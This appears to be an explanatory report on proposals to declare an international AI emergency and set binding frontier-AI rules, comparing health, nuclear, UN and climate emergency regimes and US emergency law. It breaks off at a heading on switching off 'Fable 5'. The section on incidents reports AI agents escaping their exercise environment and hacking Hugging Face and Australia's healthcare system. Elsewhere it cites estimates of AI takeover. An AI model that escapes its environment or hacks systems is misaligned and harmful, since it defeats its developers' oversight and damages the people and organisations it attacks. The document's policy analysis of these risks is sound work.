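# Declaring an International AI Emergency and the Case for Global Rules on Frontier AI

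## What an AI emergency declaration would be, and why it is being proposed

An AI emergency declaration would be a formal finding, by someone with the authority to make it, that artificial intelligence has created an emergency. No government or United Nations body appears to have issued one. Supporters do not all want the same thing, because an emergency declaration can do three different things. It can unlock legal powers. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency, which gave him authority to call reservists to active duty. A declaration can also start international coordination, as when the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) finds that an outbreak threatens to cross borders and issues recommendations to governments. Or it can simply state a political view, as the British House of Commons did in 2019 when it passed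 a non-binding climate emergency motion.

The current debate joins two proposals. One would allow governments to declare an international emergency over AI, and the other would set binding global rules for training and releasing the most capable systems. A country could support either without the other. But a declaration has little effect without rules or powers behind it, so arguments about one proposal tend to become arguments about the other.

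### Frontier models and the rules that might bind them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few developers build them with very large computing resources, and NDTV Profit's *'Unprecedented Risks'* lists reasoning, coding, research and autonomous decision-making among their tasks. Because the most capable models change over time, a law cannot simply name today's. It has to set a threshold, based on either the amount of computing used to build a model or what the model can do.

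Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. President Donald Trump now prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, according to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos*, so an American official who says "SI" may mean ordinary AI.

Unlike a pledge, a binding rule puts states or companies under a legal duty. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* recounts that shortly before Sanders's speech, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that his company would delay training its next frontier model while it strengthened its safety measures. The delay is a real limit, but Anthropic can lift it at any time. The risk management framework that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed for discussion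 at a summit in Barbados in November is also non-binding. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions. Many would benefit from that even without legal force, since by Gill's figures high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

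Rules also differ in when they apply. Training is the long computation that produces a model from data, and release is when customers or the public get to use it. A rule on release controls who may have a model after a company has built it, while a rule on training can prevent the model from being built. Two bills before the US Congress in September differ in this way. An opinion piece in Common Dreams describes a Senate bill from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, would apply earlier. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would permanently ban both the development and the deployment of superintelligence,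 and would pause other advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could face forced closure, and individual developers could face up to 20 years in prison.

A developer's internal use of a model, after training and before any release, does not fit neatly under either heading. The gap is awkward because the best-known incident of 2026 happened at that stage.

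### Who could declare an AI emergency today

Each country's law determines who can declare a national emergency. In the United States, only the president can (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Fortune).

No treaty appears to assign anyone the job of deciding when an AI incident has become an international emergency, and the essay *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* puts that question to governments as unresolved. The UN Security Council comes closest to having this authority. Under the UN Charter, it can find that a situation threatens international peace and then bind every member state, and nothing in the Charter excludes a situation caused by software. But the United States and China each hold a veto on the Council. The WHO's emergency power concerns threats to public health, so it would cover an AI incident only through its effects on people's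 health, if at all.

An AI emergency declaration has no formal precedent, and people write about it as a hypothetical. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, replied to Sanders with *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency*, which discusses the proper limits on government power "if an actual AI-related emergency were ever declared".

### The calls of 2026

On 2 December Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. Under the classification above, this was a political declaration. It gave officials no new powers, which Sanders acknowledged by asking Congress for a law.

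Sanders's case, which NDTV Profit printed in full, starts with jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy, but ranks the danger that AI might escape human control above them all. On that danger he cited people who build the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, spoke of roughly even odds of an AI takeover if progress stays on its fastest course. These are personal judgements of risks that nobody can measure, and they aren't directly comparable, because they cover different outcomes and Christiano's assumes the fastest progress. They do show that serious insiders think the risk is large. Sanders then argued that a state would shut a restaurant that made its customers sick, yet Congress lets companies develop a product that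 some of its own makers think could kill everyone. He allowed that the experts might be wrong, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry".

The Cato Institute replies that making every technology wait for government approval would prevent the best outcomes along with the worst, a loss people tend to overlook. It also objects that calling the present moment an emergency could be crying wolf, and that the public might then ignore a real AI emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack. This objection has some force against a political declaration in particular, which is easy to issue and changes no one's legal position. Cato's historical examples are uneven, though. It lists alarm over the Y2K computer bug as an earlier false fear, but programmers spent years fixing that bug before 2000.

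Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress begins in January. Gioino reported that he will then have a Senate majority behind him, but to become law the bill would also need to pass the House and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had given his own warning three months before. In a speech in Geneva on 7 September, he said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity and called for "cast-iron guarantees" on its safety, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. A week later, he wrote in an open letter to states and AI developers that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues'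 *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he wanted the governments that host frontier developers to verify what AI systems can do and to require companies to report serious incidents and examine how their work affects human rights. He said the United States and China in particular should align their approaches so that competition between them does not lower standards.

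Türk's letter was also a political statement. It declared no emergency, and his office cannot bind a state or a company. The letter was closer to a demand for permanent rules than to an emergency procedure. He did ask for coordination. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* quotes his call for states and companies to "mobilise urgently through multilateral fora", but he had no power to begin that work himself.

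Gill said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017. The UN has 193 member states, so this is a large share of the world's governments and a steep rise. The count shows attention to AI but not necessarily agreement about it. A leader who fears a takeover by machines and one who fears that poor countries will miss out on the technology may both have been counted, and they would want opposite things from a treaty. Gill was also promoting a summit when he gave the figure. The documents that states have signed are firmer evidence of agreement. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Earlier in the year, former presidents and prime ministers, Nobel laureates and AI figures had made a similar appeal in The Elders' *Governments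 must act now to manage AI for the public good*, which described the gap in governance as "becoming a crisis". None of these texts is an emergency declaration with legal effect.

### The incidents behind the calls

The alarm comes from incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment the company was using for an exercise and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The attack went on for days, and by the account in Common Dreams nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported other hacking incidents involving their systems, and in September, as Sanders told the Senate, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the national healthcare system. Türk's office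 cited the Hugging Face attack as a sign that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards. Amodei went further, fearing that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. This is one executive's forecast, and the strongest part of the case for doing something is the intrusions themselves, which the developers or their victims have disclosed.

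### The November outages

Sanders also reminded the Senate of recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and of an outage on the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Because he mentioned them in a speech about AI as an emergency, just before a passage on AI-assisted cyberattacks, many listeners will have inferred that AI caused them. He did not say so, and the evidence so far does not support it.

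The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* counts seven major system failures between 12 and 17 November. The most disruptive, in air traffic communications, began with a router installation. According to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel*, Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a House committee on 1 December that technicians had tried and failed in October to install a new router at a radio communications centre in El Dorado, Arkansas. On 13 November a technician returned, struggled again and forced the installation through, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line he was connecting. A backup copper line then produced a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. Departures across the country stopped for four hours, and airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights.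 L3Harris, the FAA's contractor, put more weight on an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither account involves AI.

Microsoft's email failure came from a hidden software defect in its network gateway servers, which changes in traffic and reduced capacity made worse, according to outage timelines used by The Indian Express. The Daily Beast reported that JPMorgan Chase blamed its banking trouble on a software glitch.

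The NSA outage is indirectly connected to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the network went down after an attempt to patch serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of the world's websites, and that some systems did not restart. AI tools had helped researchers exploit those flaws, and agencies and companies were hurrying to fix them. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, offered a general explanation in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026): AI finds weaknesses in enormous numbers of systems at once, everybody patches at once, and old systems fail under the strain. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports that specialists also blamed ageing infrastructure and the pace of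 patching. This explanation is plausible for the NSA but does not fit the router in Arkansas.

Clayton said flatly that the outages were not a cyberattack. In *NSA Down*, Skinner and Miller found no evidence on 17 November that tied the failures together, although hackers did carry out one attack that week, planting malicious code on websites used by as many as 178 organisations. The one prominent person to claim that AI itself brought the systems down was Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who told Fox News that he had it from "one guy in the tech industry". The router findings have since removed the largest item from his list.

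The episode is a warning for anyone drafting an emergency procedure. Such a procedure needs a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that allows or requires a declaration. If the trigger had been a widespread failure of critical infrastructure, a badly fitted router would have set it off on 13 November. The FAA chief did not report the cause to Congress until 18 days later, and by then people in the United States and Britain had already been panic-buying generators.

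### Four positions

Most views on what to do fall into four groups. Some people want an agreed emergency mechanism, in which governments settle in advance who may declare an AI emergency, what would trigger it, and what each state must then do. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* supports this approach and argues that existing law on health emergencies and nuclear accidents provides most of what is needed, without a complicated new institution. Others think emergency planning is not enough and want a standing international body with common rules for frontier AI. Supporters of prohibition want a treaty that bars every state from building superintelligence, and the Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements for this purpose. Opponents of binding global rules expect such controls to do more harm than good, and would leave governments to deal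 with particular harms as they appear.

These camps disagree about the size of the danger and about two more practical questions. The first is whether anyone could verify limits on frontier AI, and whether the United States and China would accept them. The second is whether emergencies tend to produce good rules, or powers that governments abuse and then refuse to give up.

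## How international emergency regimes work

Proposals for an AI emergency procedure borrow from the treaty regimes for epidemics, nuclear accidents and threats to peace. These regimes differ in who decides that an emergency exists, what test applies, and whether anyone has a legal duty to act afterwards.

### Epidemics: from a local report to a global alert

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding WHO rules on reporting and responding to disease that can cross borders. Governments rewrote them in 2005 because the old version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever and had been no help against SARS two years earlier. They now have 197 parties, partly because of an unusual provision in the WHO's constitution. Once the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states, adopts such regulations, they bind every member that does not object by a deadline, whereas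 an ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

When national officials receive an urgent report of unusual illness, they should assess it within 48 hours using the four criteria in Annex 2 of the Regulations. They consider whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If any two are true, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, the state must report even a single case.

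The 24 hours run from the government's own assessment, so a government that delays assessing an outbreak also delays its deadline. Two other articles partly make up for this. They allow the WHO to act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press, and require a government to give a first reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks about them. For example, PAHO (2026), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, dates the first sign of the current Ebola epidemic to 5 May 2026, when the WHO picked up reports of a cluster of severe illness and deaths in a gold-mining area of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Laboratories identified the virus nine or ten days later.

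Only the WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General must consult the affected state but does not need its consent. Normally he also convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, whose advice he must consider but may reject. In July 2022 the committee's members split nine to six against declaring an emergency over mpox, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one.

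On 17 May 2026, Director-General Tedros declared a PHEIC over Ebola after speaking to the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda. He convened the expert committee two days later, and it agreed with him. Tedros said in a briefing that no Director-General had ever declared a PHEIC before convening the committee (WHO, 2026).

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out Tedros's reasoning, which follows the three-part test. The event was extraordinary because the DRC had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths from a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. It had already spread to Uganda, where two travellers from the DRC had fallen ill in the capital, Kampala. It also needed international coordination, partly to find out how large it was. At that point, laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the affected province. Tedros treated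 the uncertainty as a reason to declare an emergency, because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many more cases were going undetected. The test allows this because it concerns risk and sets no minimum number of deaths.

### What a health emergency obliges states to do

A PHEIC allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice. WHO published its Ebola recommendations in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) on 22 May, five days after the declaration. It advised the DRC and Uganda to declare emergencies under their own laws, to monitor the contacts of Ebola patients for 21 days, and to screen travellers leaving the country. It advised against suspending flights from affected countries or refusing entry to their travellers, and asked every state to report quarterly on its actions.

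The WHO has no police and can't quarantine anyone, so its declaration of an international emergency works mainly by prompting governments to use powers they already have.

Some duties under the International Health Regulations are binding. A state that goes beyond the WHO's advice and significantly interferes with international travel must tell the WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons. But the Regulations contain no penalty for failing to do so. In 2024 states created a committee to oversee implementation. The United States and the European Union wanted it to check compliance, while the African group at the WHO preferred a forum for consultation. The final version is closer to what the African group wanted.

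Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Renewal can become routine. The polio emergency that the WHO declared in May 2014 was still in force in 2025.

### How fast the declarations came

| Outbreak | First notice | PHEIC declared | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Ebola, DRC | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
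| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days |

By the time of the 2014 declaration, the affected countries had reported 932 deaths. Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained the following year showed senior WHO staff worrying that a declaration would anger those countries' governments and damage their economies.

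The same worry prolonged the longest delay in the table. In June 2019, after Ebola had killed more than 1,300 people in the DRC and crossed into Uganda, the Emergency Committee declined for the third time to recommend a declaration. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said that the committee saw no benefit in a declaration and a risk of serious loss, according to allAfrica's *WHO Under Pressure Over Ebola Response*. He probably meant losses from travel and trade restrictions. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the medical charity Wellcome, thought a declaration was justified because it would have brought political support and money. The committee changed its advice a month later, after the virus reached Goma, a city of almost two million people on the Rwandan border. The committee's chair, Robert Steffen, pleaded with governments not to use the declaration as an excuse for restrictions, according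 to allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*.

The WHO acted faster on COVID-19. It learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to recommend a declaration, partly because there were few cases outside China. It met again on 30 January and recommended one, which Tedros issued the same day. There were then fewer than 100 known cases outside China, so the declaration still came early enough to be useful.

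The intervals understate how long the world took to respond, because they begin only when someone notices the outbreak. In 2026 the virus had been circulating for some time before 5 May, and the first investigation found that 80 people had already died.

### What states did afterwards

Governments have failed to follow the WHO both by doing too little and by doing too much. After the COVID-19 declaration, many did too little. The independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for the WHO in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month, in which most countries watched and waited. They took the threat seriously in March, when hospitals filled up and the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, began using the word "pandemic", which had no legal meaning under the International Health Regulations at the time.

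The other failure is that states close their borders against the WHO's advice. The panel that reviewed the 2014 response found that nearly a quarter of the WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not called for. In 2026 the restrictions started within a day of the declaration, when American agencies announced entry restrictions on 18 May under the Public Health Service Act, according to CDC's *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas*. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) lists the restrictions that followed. Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry on 19 May. A week later, after the WHO had published its advice against such bans, Canada announced a 90-day ban on residents of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, although the declaration had not named South Sudan. In July the United States barred its own citizens in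 the DRC from flying home commercially until they had spent 21 days in a third country.

The European Union followed the advice. Its health committee saw no need to screen arriving passengers, and the European Commission kept to that view after the United States urged Europe in June to impose restrictions before the football World Cup. Other countries' bans still affected European airlines. KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, near Kampala, because crews who had flown there would have faced restrictions elsewhere.

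Some of these governments may have judged their own risk correctly, but the WHO objects to travel bans because of their effects on everyone else. Bans push travellers to unguarded crossings, hold up medical supplies and punish the country that raised the alarm. Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026) records Tedros's fear that this punishment would make governments less open about outbreaks. In November 2021, other countries halted flights within days of South Africa reporting the Omicron variant of COVID-19. The IHR depend on honest reporting, so they need to protect the states that report, but they have never managed to do so.

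The fast declaration of 2026 did not stop the epidemic. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the emergency was still in force. Nearly two-thirds of the deaths in the latest three weeks had happened outside treatment centres, which means health workers were still finding many patients too late or not at all. Uganda did much better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published in August, praised the country's rapid control of the virus and noted that it had found no new case since 16 July. Both countries came under the declaration on the same day, but Uganda had only two confirmed cases then, while the DRC had a large undetected outbreak in a province at war. The comparison can't show how much the declaration helped, but it suggests that local conditions mattered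 more.

Nor did the declaration bring much money by itself. Three days after it, the WHO had released $3.9 million from its emergency fund.

### The "pandemic emergency" tier

After COVID-19, many governments thought a PHEIC was too weak an alarm, so in 2024 the World Health Assembly added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. The official text, printed in the Council of the EU's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, defines it as a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely within several states, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also threaten to overwhelm their health systems and to cause substantial social or economic disruption, and it must require rapid international action beyond the health sector. The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as a PHEIC. In May 2026, Tedros decided that the Ebola epidemic did not reach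 this level.

The higher tier adds little legal force because the recommendations that follow are still advice. The same amendments give the WHO a larger role in helping countries obtain vaccines and medicines, but that applies in any PHEIC. States rejected a proposal for a lower tier, an "early action alert" for events that need advice but are not full emergencies. The Emergency Committee therefore still faces the choice it faced in 2019, between an alarm that may prompt travel bans and no formal alarm.

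Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the amendments first, and they plan to withdraw their rejections once that happens. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mainly the view that the Regulations intrude on national sovereignty. The United States had started the amendment process in January 2022, under a different president, by proposing a long list of changes. It is not entirely clear what legal effect a pandemic emergency would have for a state that has not accepted the category.

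### Nuclear accidents: a duty to tell the neighbours

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had found radioactive contamination on their shoes and Sweden had begun asking questions. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some people want to copy for AI, adopted two conventions. They could move that quickly because the negotiators built on voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on the same subjects in the two years before the accident.

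Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the accident itself triggers the duty to notify, without any declaration. If radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety, the state where the accident happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, its radiation measurements and the protective steps it is taking. The convention sets no numerical threshold for how much radiation matters. The state that had the accident makes the first judgement and faces no set penalty if it judges wrongly. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

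The second convention, on assistance, lets a state ask other parties or the IAEA for help. They must answer promptly but may refuse. The state that asked keeps overall control of the operation on its territory, which makes it easier to accept foreign experts.

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 tested the notification duty. The IAEA heard of the earthquake within hours from its own seismic safety centre and contacted the Japanese authorities, who told it the same day about the emergency at the plant. The details came more slowly. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, complained about the flow of information and flew to Tokyo within a week to improve it. Japan first rated the accident at level 4 on the international seven-point scale and did not raise it to level 7 until 12 April. In early April the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea,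 and South Korea protested that nobody had warned it. Japan admitted in its report to the IAEA that June that its notice to neighbouring countries had not always been sufficient.

Japan had no wish to hide the 2011 Fukushima accident, but it did not know what was happening inside the reactors. A state cannot report information it does not have, whatever its reporting duties. After the accident, the IAEA's members asked the agency to publish its own analysis and forecasts in future emergencies. Until then, it had mostly passed on what the affected state told it.

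The duty to notify works far less well when a state doesn't want to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe measured a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any accident had happened, and no state ever notified one. Europe knew about the cloud only because its instruments detected it. An AI accident inside a company's data centre would leave no similar trace for neighbouring countries to measure.

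### The Security Council: binding powers and a veto

The Security Council's power to bind every UN member under Article 25 of the UN Charter is the strongest emergency power in international law. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, none of which the Charter defines. It can then call for provisional measures under Article 40, order sanctions under Article 41 and authorise military force under Article 42.

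Iraq's invasion of Kuwait shows how quickly the UN Security Council can move through this sequence. On 2 August 1990, the day of the invasion, the Council found a breach of the peace and demanded that Iraq withdraw. Four days later it banned almost all trade with Iraq, and in November it authorised force. The Council can also impose new legal duties on all states within weeks, which no other body can do. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets.

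A UN Security Council decision needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against it. An abstention does not block it. A permanent member can veto a resolution against itself, as Russia did in February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine.

In Resolution 2177, adopted on 18 September 2014, the Council also determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 states sponsored the text, and all fifteen members voted for it. But the Council did not say that it was acting under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that contains Articles 39 to 42, and it ordered nothing. It called on states to lift their travel restrictions and urged them to send help. The resolution helped raise the political importance of the outbreak,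 and the UN set up its first emergency health mission a day later. It did much less to keep borders open. Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries in October, after both the WHO and the Council had advised against such measures.

The Security Council handled COVID-19 worse than Ebola. It did not adopt a resolution until 1 July 2020, five months after the WHO's declaration, because the United States and China quarrelled over whether the text should mention the WHO. The resolution mainly asked warring parties to pause their fighting. This precedent is more troubling for an AI emergency than the Ebola one, because no permanent member had much to lose from a resolution on West Africa, while an emergency involving frontier AI would very likely concern a company or laboratory in the United States or China.

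### When the Council is stuck: the General Assembly

In 1950, with the Security Council deadlocked over Korea, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution called *Uniting for Peace*. If a veto prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to peace, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. The request can come from a majority of UN members or from any nine Council members, and the permanent members cannot veto the Council members' request.

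The UN General Assembly can only make recommendations. In its eleventh emergency session, which opened four days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw and five voted against, but Russia did not comply. The procedure has worked better when the countries concerned were ready to give way. During the Suez crisis in 1956, the first emergency session called for a ceasefire and created a UN force to supervise it. Britain and France accepted under heavy American financial pressure, and Egypt agreed to let the force in. An emergency session on AI could assemble a large majority within days and show which governments did not support it, but it could not compel any of them to stop a training run.

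### The Emergency Platform that states did not create

Each of these regimes covers a particular kind of danger. In March 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a broader procedure for any "complex global shock", meaning a crisis that hits many countries and several parts of life at once. His examples included pandemics, accidents with biological agents, disruptions to trade or finance, large-scale destructive cyber activity, and unforeseen events. An AI-driven attack on computer networks would have fitted the list.

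Guterres wanted the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene an Emergency Platform, which would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts. The Secretary-General would first consult the presidents of the Assembly and the Council, the countries concerned and regional bodies, but could then act without a new vote. The Platform would be a temporary arrangement, not a new organisation, and would have no power to give orders. It was meant to avoid weeks of argument among governments about who should take part.

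Some governments feared that a standing power to convene a platform for responding to complex global shocks would give the Secretary-General too much discretion or duplicate agencies such as the WHO. The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, does not grant that power. It describes such shocks in much the same terms as the original proposal and agrees that the UN should respond to them more coherently. But it asks the Secretary-General only to consider ways of strengthening that response, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. If states would not accept a power to convene a platform, they are unlikely to give an official the power to halt an industry. They might still accept a narrower mandate with a clearer trigger, as they have for disease.

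### Climate emergencies: declarations without a regime

Climate declarations are by far the most common kind of emergency declaration, and nearly all are political statements. The council of Darebin, in Melbourne, issued the first in December 2016. Campaigners have since counted declarations by more than 2,300 jurisdictions, mostly local councils, in about 40 countries. No treaty provides for these declarations. Any assembly can pass one by simple majority, using whatever criteria it chooses, and officials usually gain no new powers from it.

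An emergency declaration may do little to constrain a government. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline.

It is harder to tell whether the declarations changed policy. The United Kingdom wrote a target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law eight weeks after the House of Commons passed its motion, but the law would probably have passed anyway. Ministers had asked their official advisers for a recommendation on the target the previous October, and the advisers published it the day after the motion. In British local government, Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (*Climatic Change*, 2021) described a gap between what councils had declared and what they were doing, and pointed to their limited powers and money. Councils that declared an emergency were very likely those that already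 cared most about the climate, so simply comparing them with other councils exaggerates the effect. Most of the studies examine declarations and plans, and few measure emissions.

Climate emergency declarations give campaigners a promise to quote, and many councils went on to write climate plans and set target dates. But as emergency procedures, they lack a trigger and a way to end, and they assign no one a task.

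### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Binding effect | Speed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEIC under the IHR | Extraordinary event that risks spreading disease across borders and may need a coordinated response | WHO Director-General, normally after expert advice | Reporting duties bind; recommendations do not | 12 to 350 days in the four cases above |
| Pandemic emergency under the IHR | A PHEIC from a communicable disease, with wide spread, strained health systems and serious disruption, or a high risk of them | WHO Director-General | As for a PHEIC; unclear for states that rejected the 2024 amendments | Tedros considered it in May 2026 and did not declare it |
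| Nuclear notification convention | Accident with a possible cross-border release that matters for safety | The state where the accident happened; no declaration | Duty to notify and inform, with no set penalty | Same day at Fukushima, with details much later; no notice in 2017 |
| Nuclear assistance convention | A state's request for help | The requesting state, then each state it asks | Duty to answer promptly, but not to help | Depends on the request |
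| UN Security Council | Threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Can bind all UN members | Same day for Kuwait in 1990; five months after the WHO's declaration for COVID-19 |
| General Assembly emergency special session | Apparent threat to peace on which a veto has blocked the Council | Nine Council members or a majority of UN members call it; the Assembly then votes | Recommendations only | Can meet within 24 hours; opened four days after the invasion of Ukraine |
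| Emergency Platform (proposed in 2023, not adopted) | Complex global shock | UN Secretary-General, after consultation | None; would convene and coordinate | Never used |
| Climate emergency declarations | No agreed test | Any parliament or council | Usually none | Not tied to a single event |

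## What national emergency powers could do to AI developers

If an international body declared an AI emergency, a national authority would still have to order any servers shut down. Even the UN Security Council gives its orders to states, and a state's officials need a domestic law that lets them order a data centre shut down. The practical value of a declaration therefore depends on the powers a few governments already have, above all the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

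### American emergency statutes

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency but does not define one. The declaration only lets him use powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, more than 130 by the Brennan Center's count, and he must name the ones he intends to use. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto the resolution.

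Congress wrote none of these statutes with AI models in mind. The closest to a shutdown power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. It is unclear whether a data centre counts as such a facility, and an accident at an AI company is unlikely to count as a threat of war.

The emergency law that US presidents use most often is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, mainly for sanctions. It lets them block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The law firm Dorsey (2026) summarises the test for using it as an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates primarily outside the United States. A dangerous Chinese model might meet that test, but an American model that escaped from a laboratory in California probably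 would not.

The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA on 20 February 2026. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held by six votes to three that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight". According to SCOTUSblog (2026), he also found no earlier president who had read them that way. The ruling does not affect sanctions. But the same majority would probably be sceptical of a president who claimed that IEEPA let him halt a training run, because he would also be drawing a large new power from a few general words.

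The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic industry, and the president can use it without declaring an emergency. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and use government money to expand production. The Conference Board, a business research group, also lists a power to order assessments of industry. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's information powers to make developers report on how they trained and tested their largest models. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

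Congress designed the Defense Production Act to increase industrial production, and the Act contains no general power to close a factory. A president could perhaps use it to make data centres run government computing jobs first, which would delay AI training without forbidding it. The Act once allowed the president to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2024). In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills because no statute authorised it.

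The Act also needs regular renewal. Congress's last extension set it to expire on 30 September 2026, except for a few provisions, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Support for the Act itself crosses party lines, since a House committee approved an overhaul in April by 41 votes to none, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

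### How Washington switched off Fable 5

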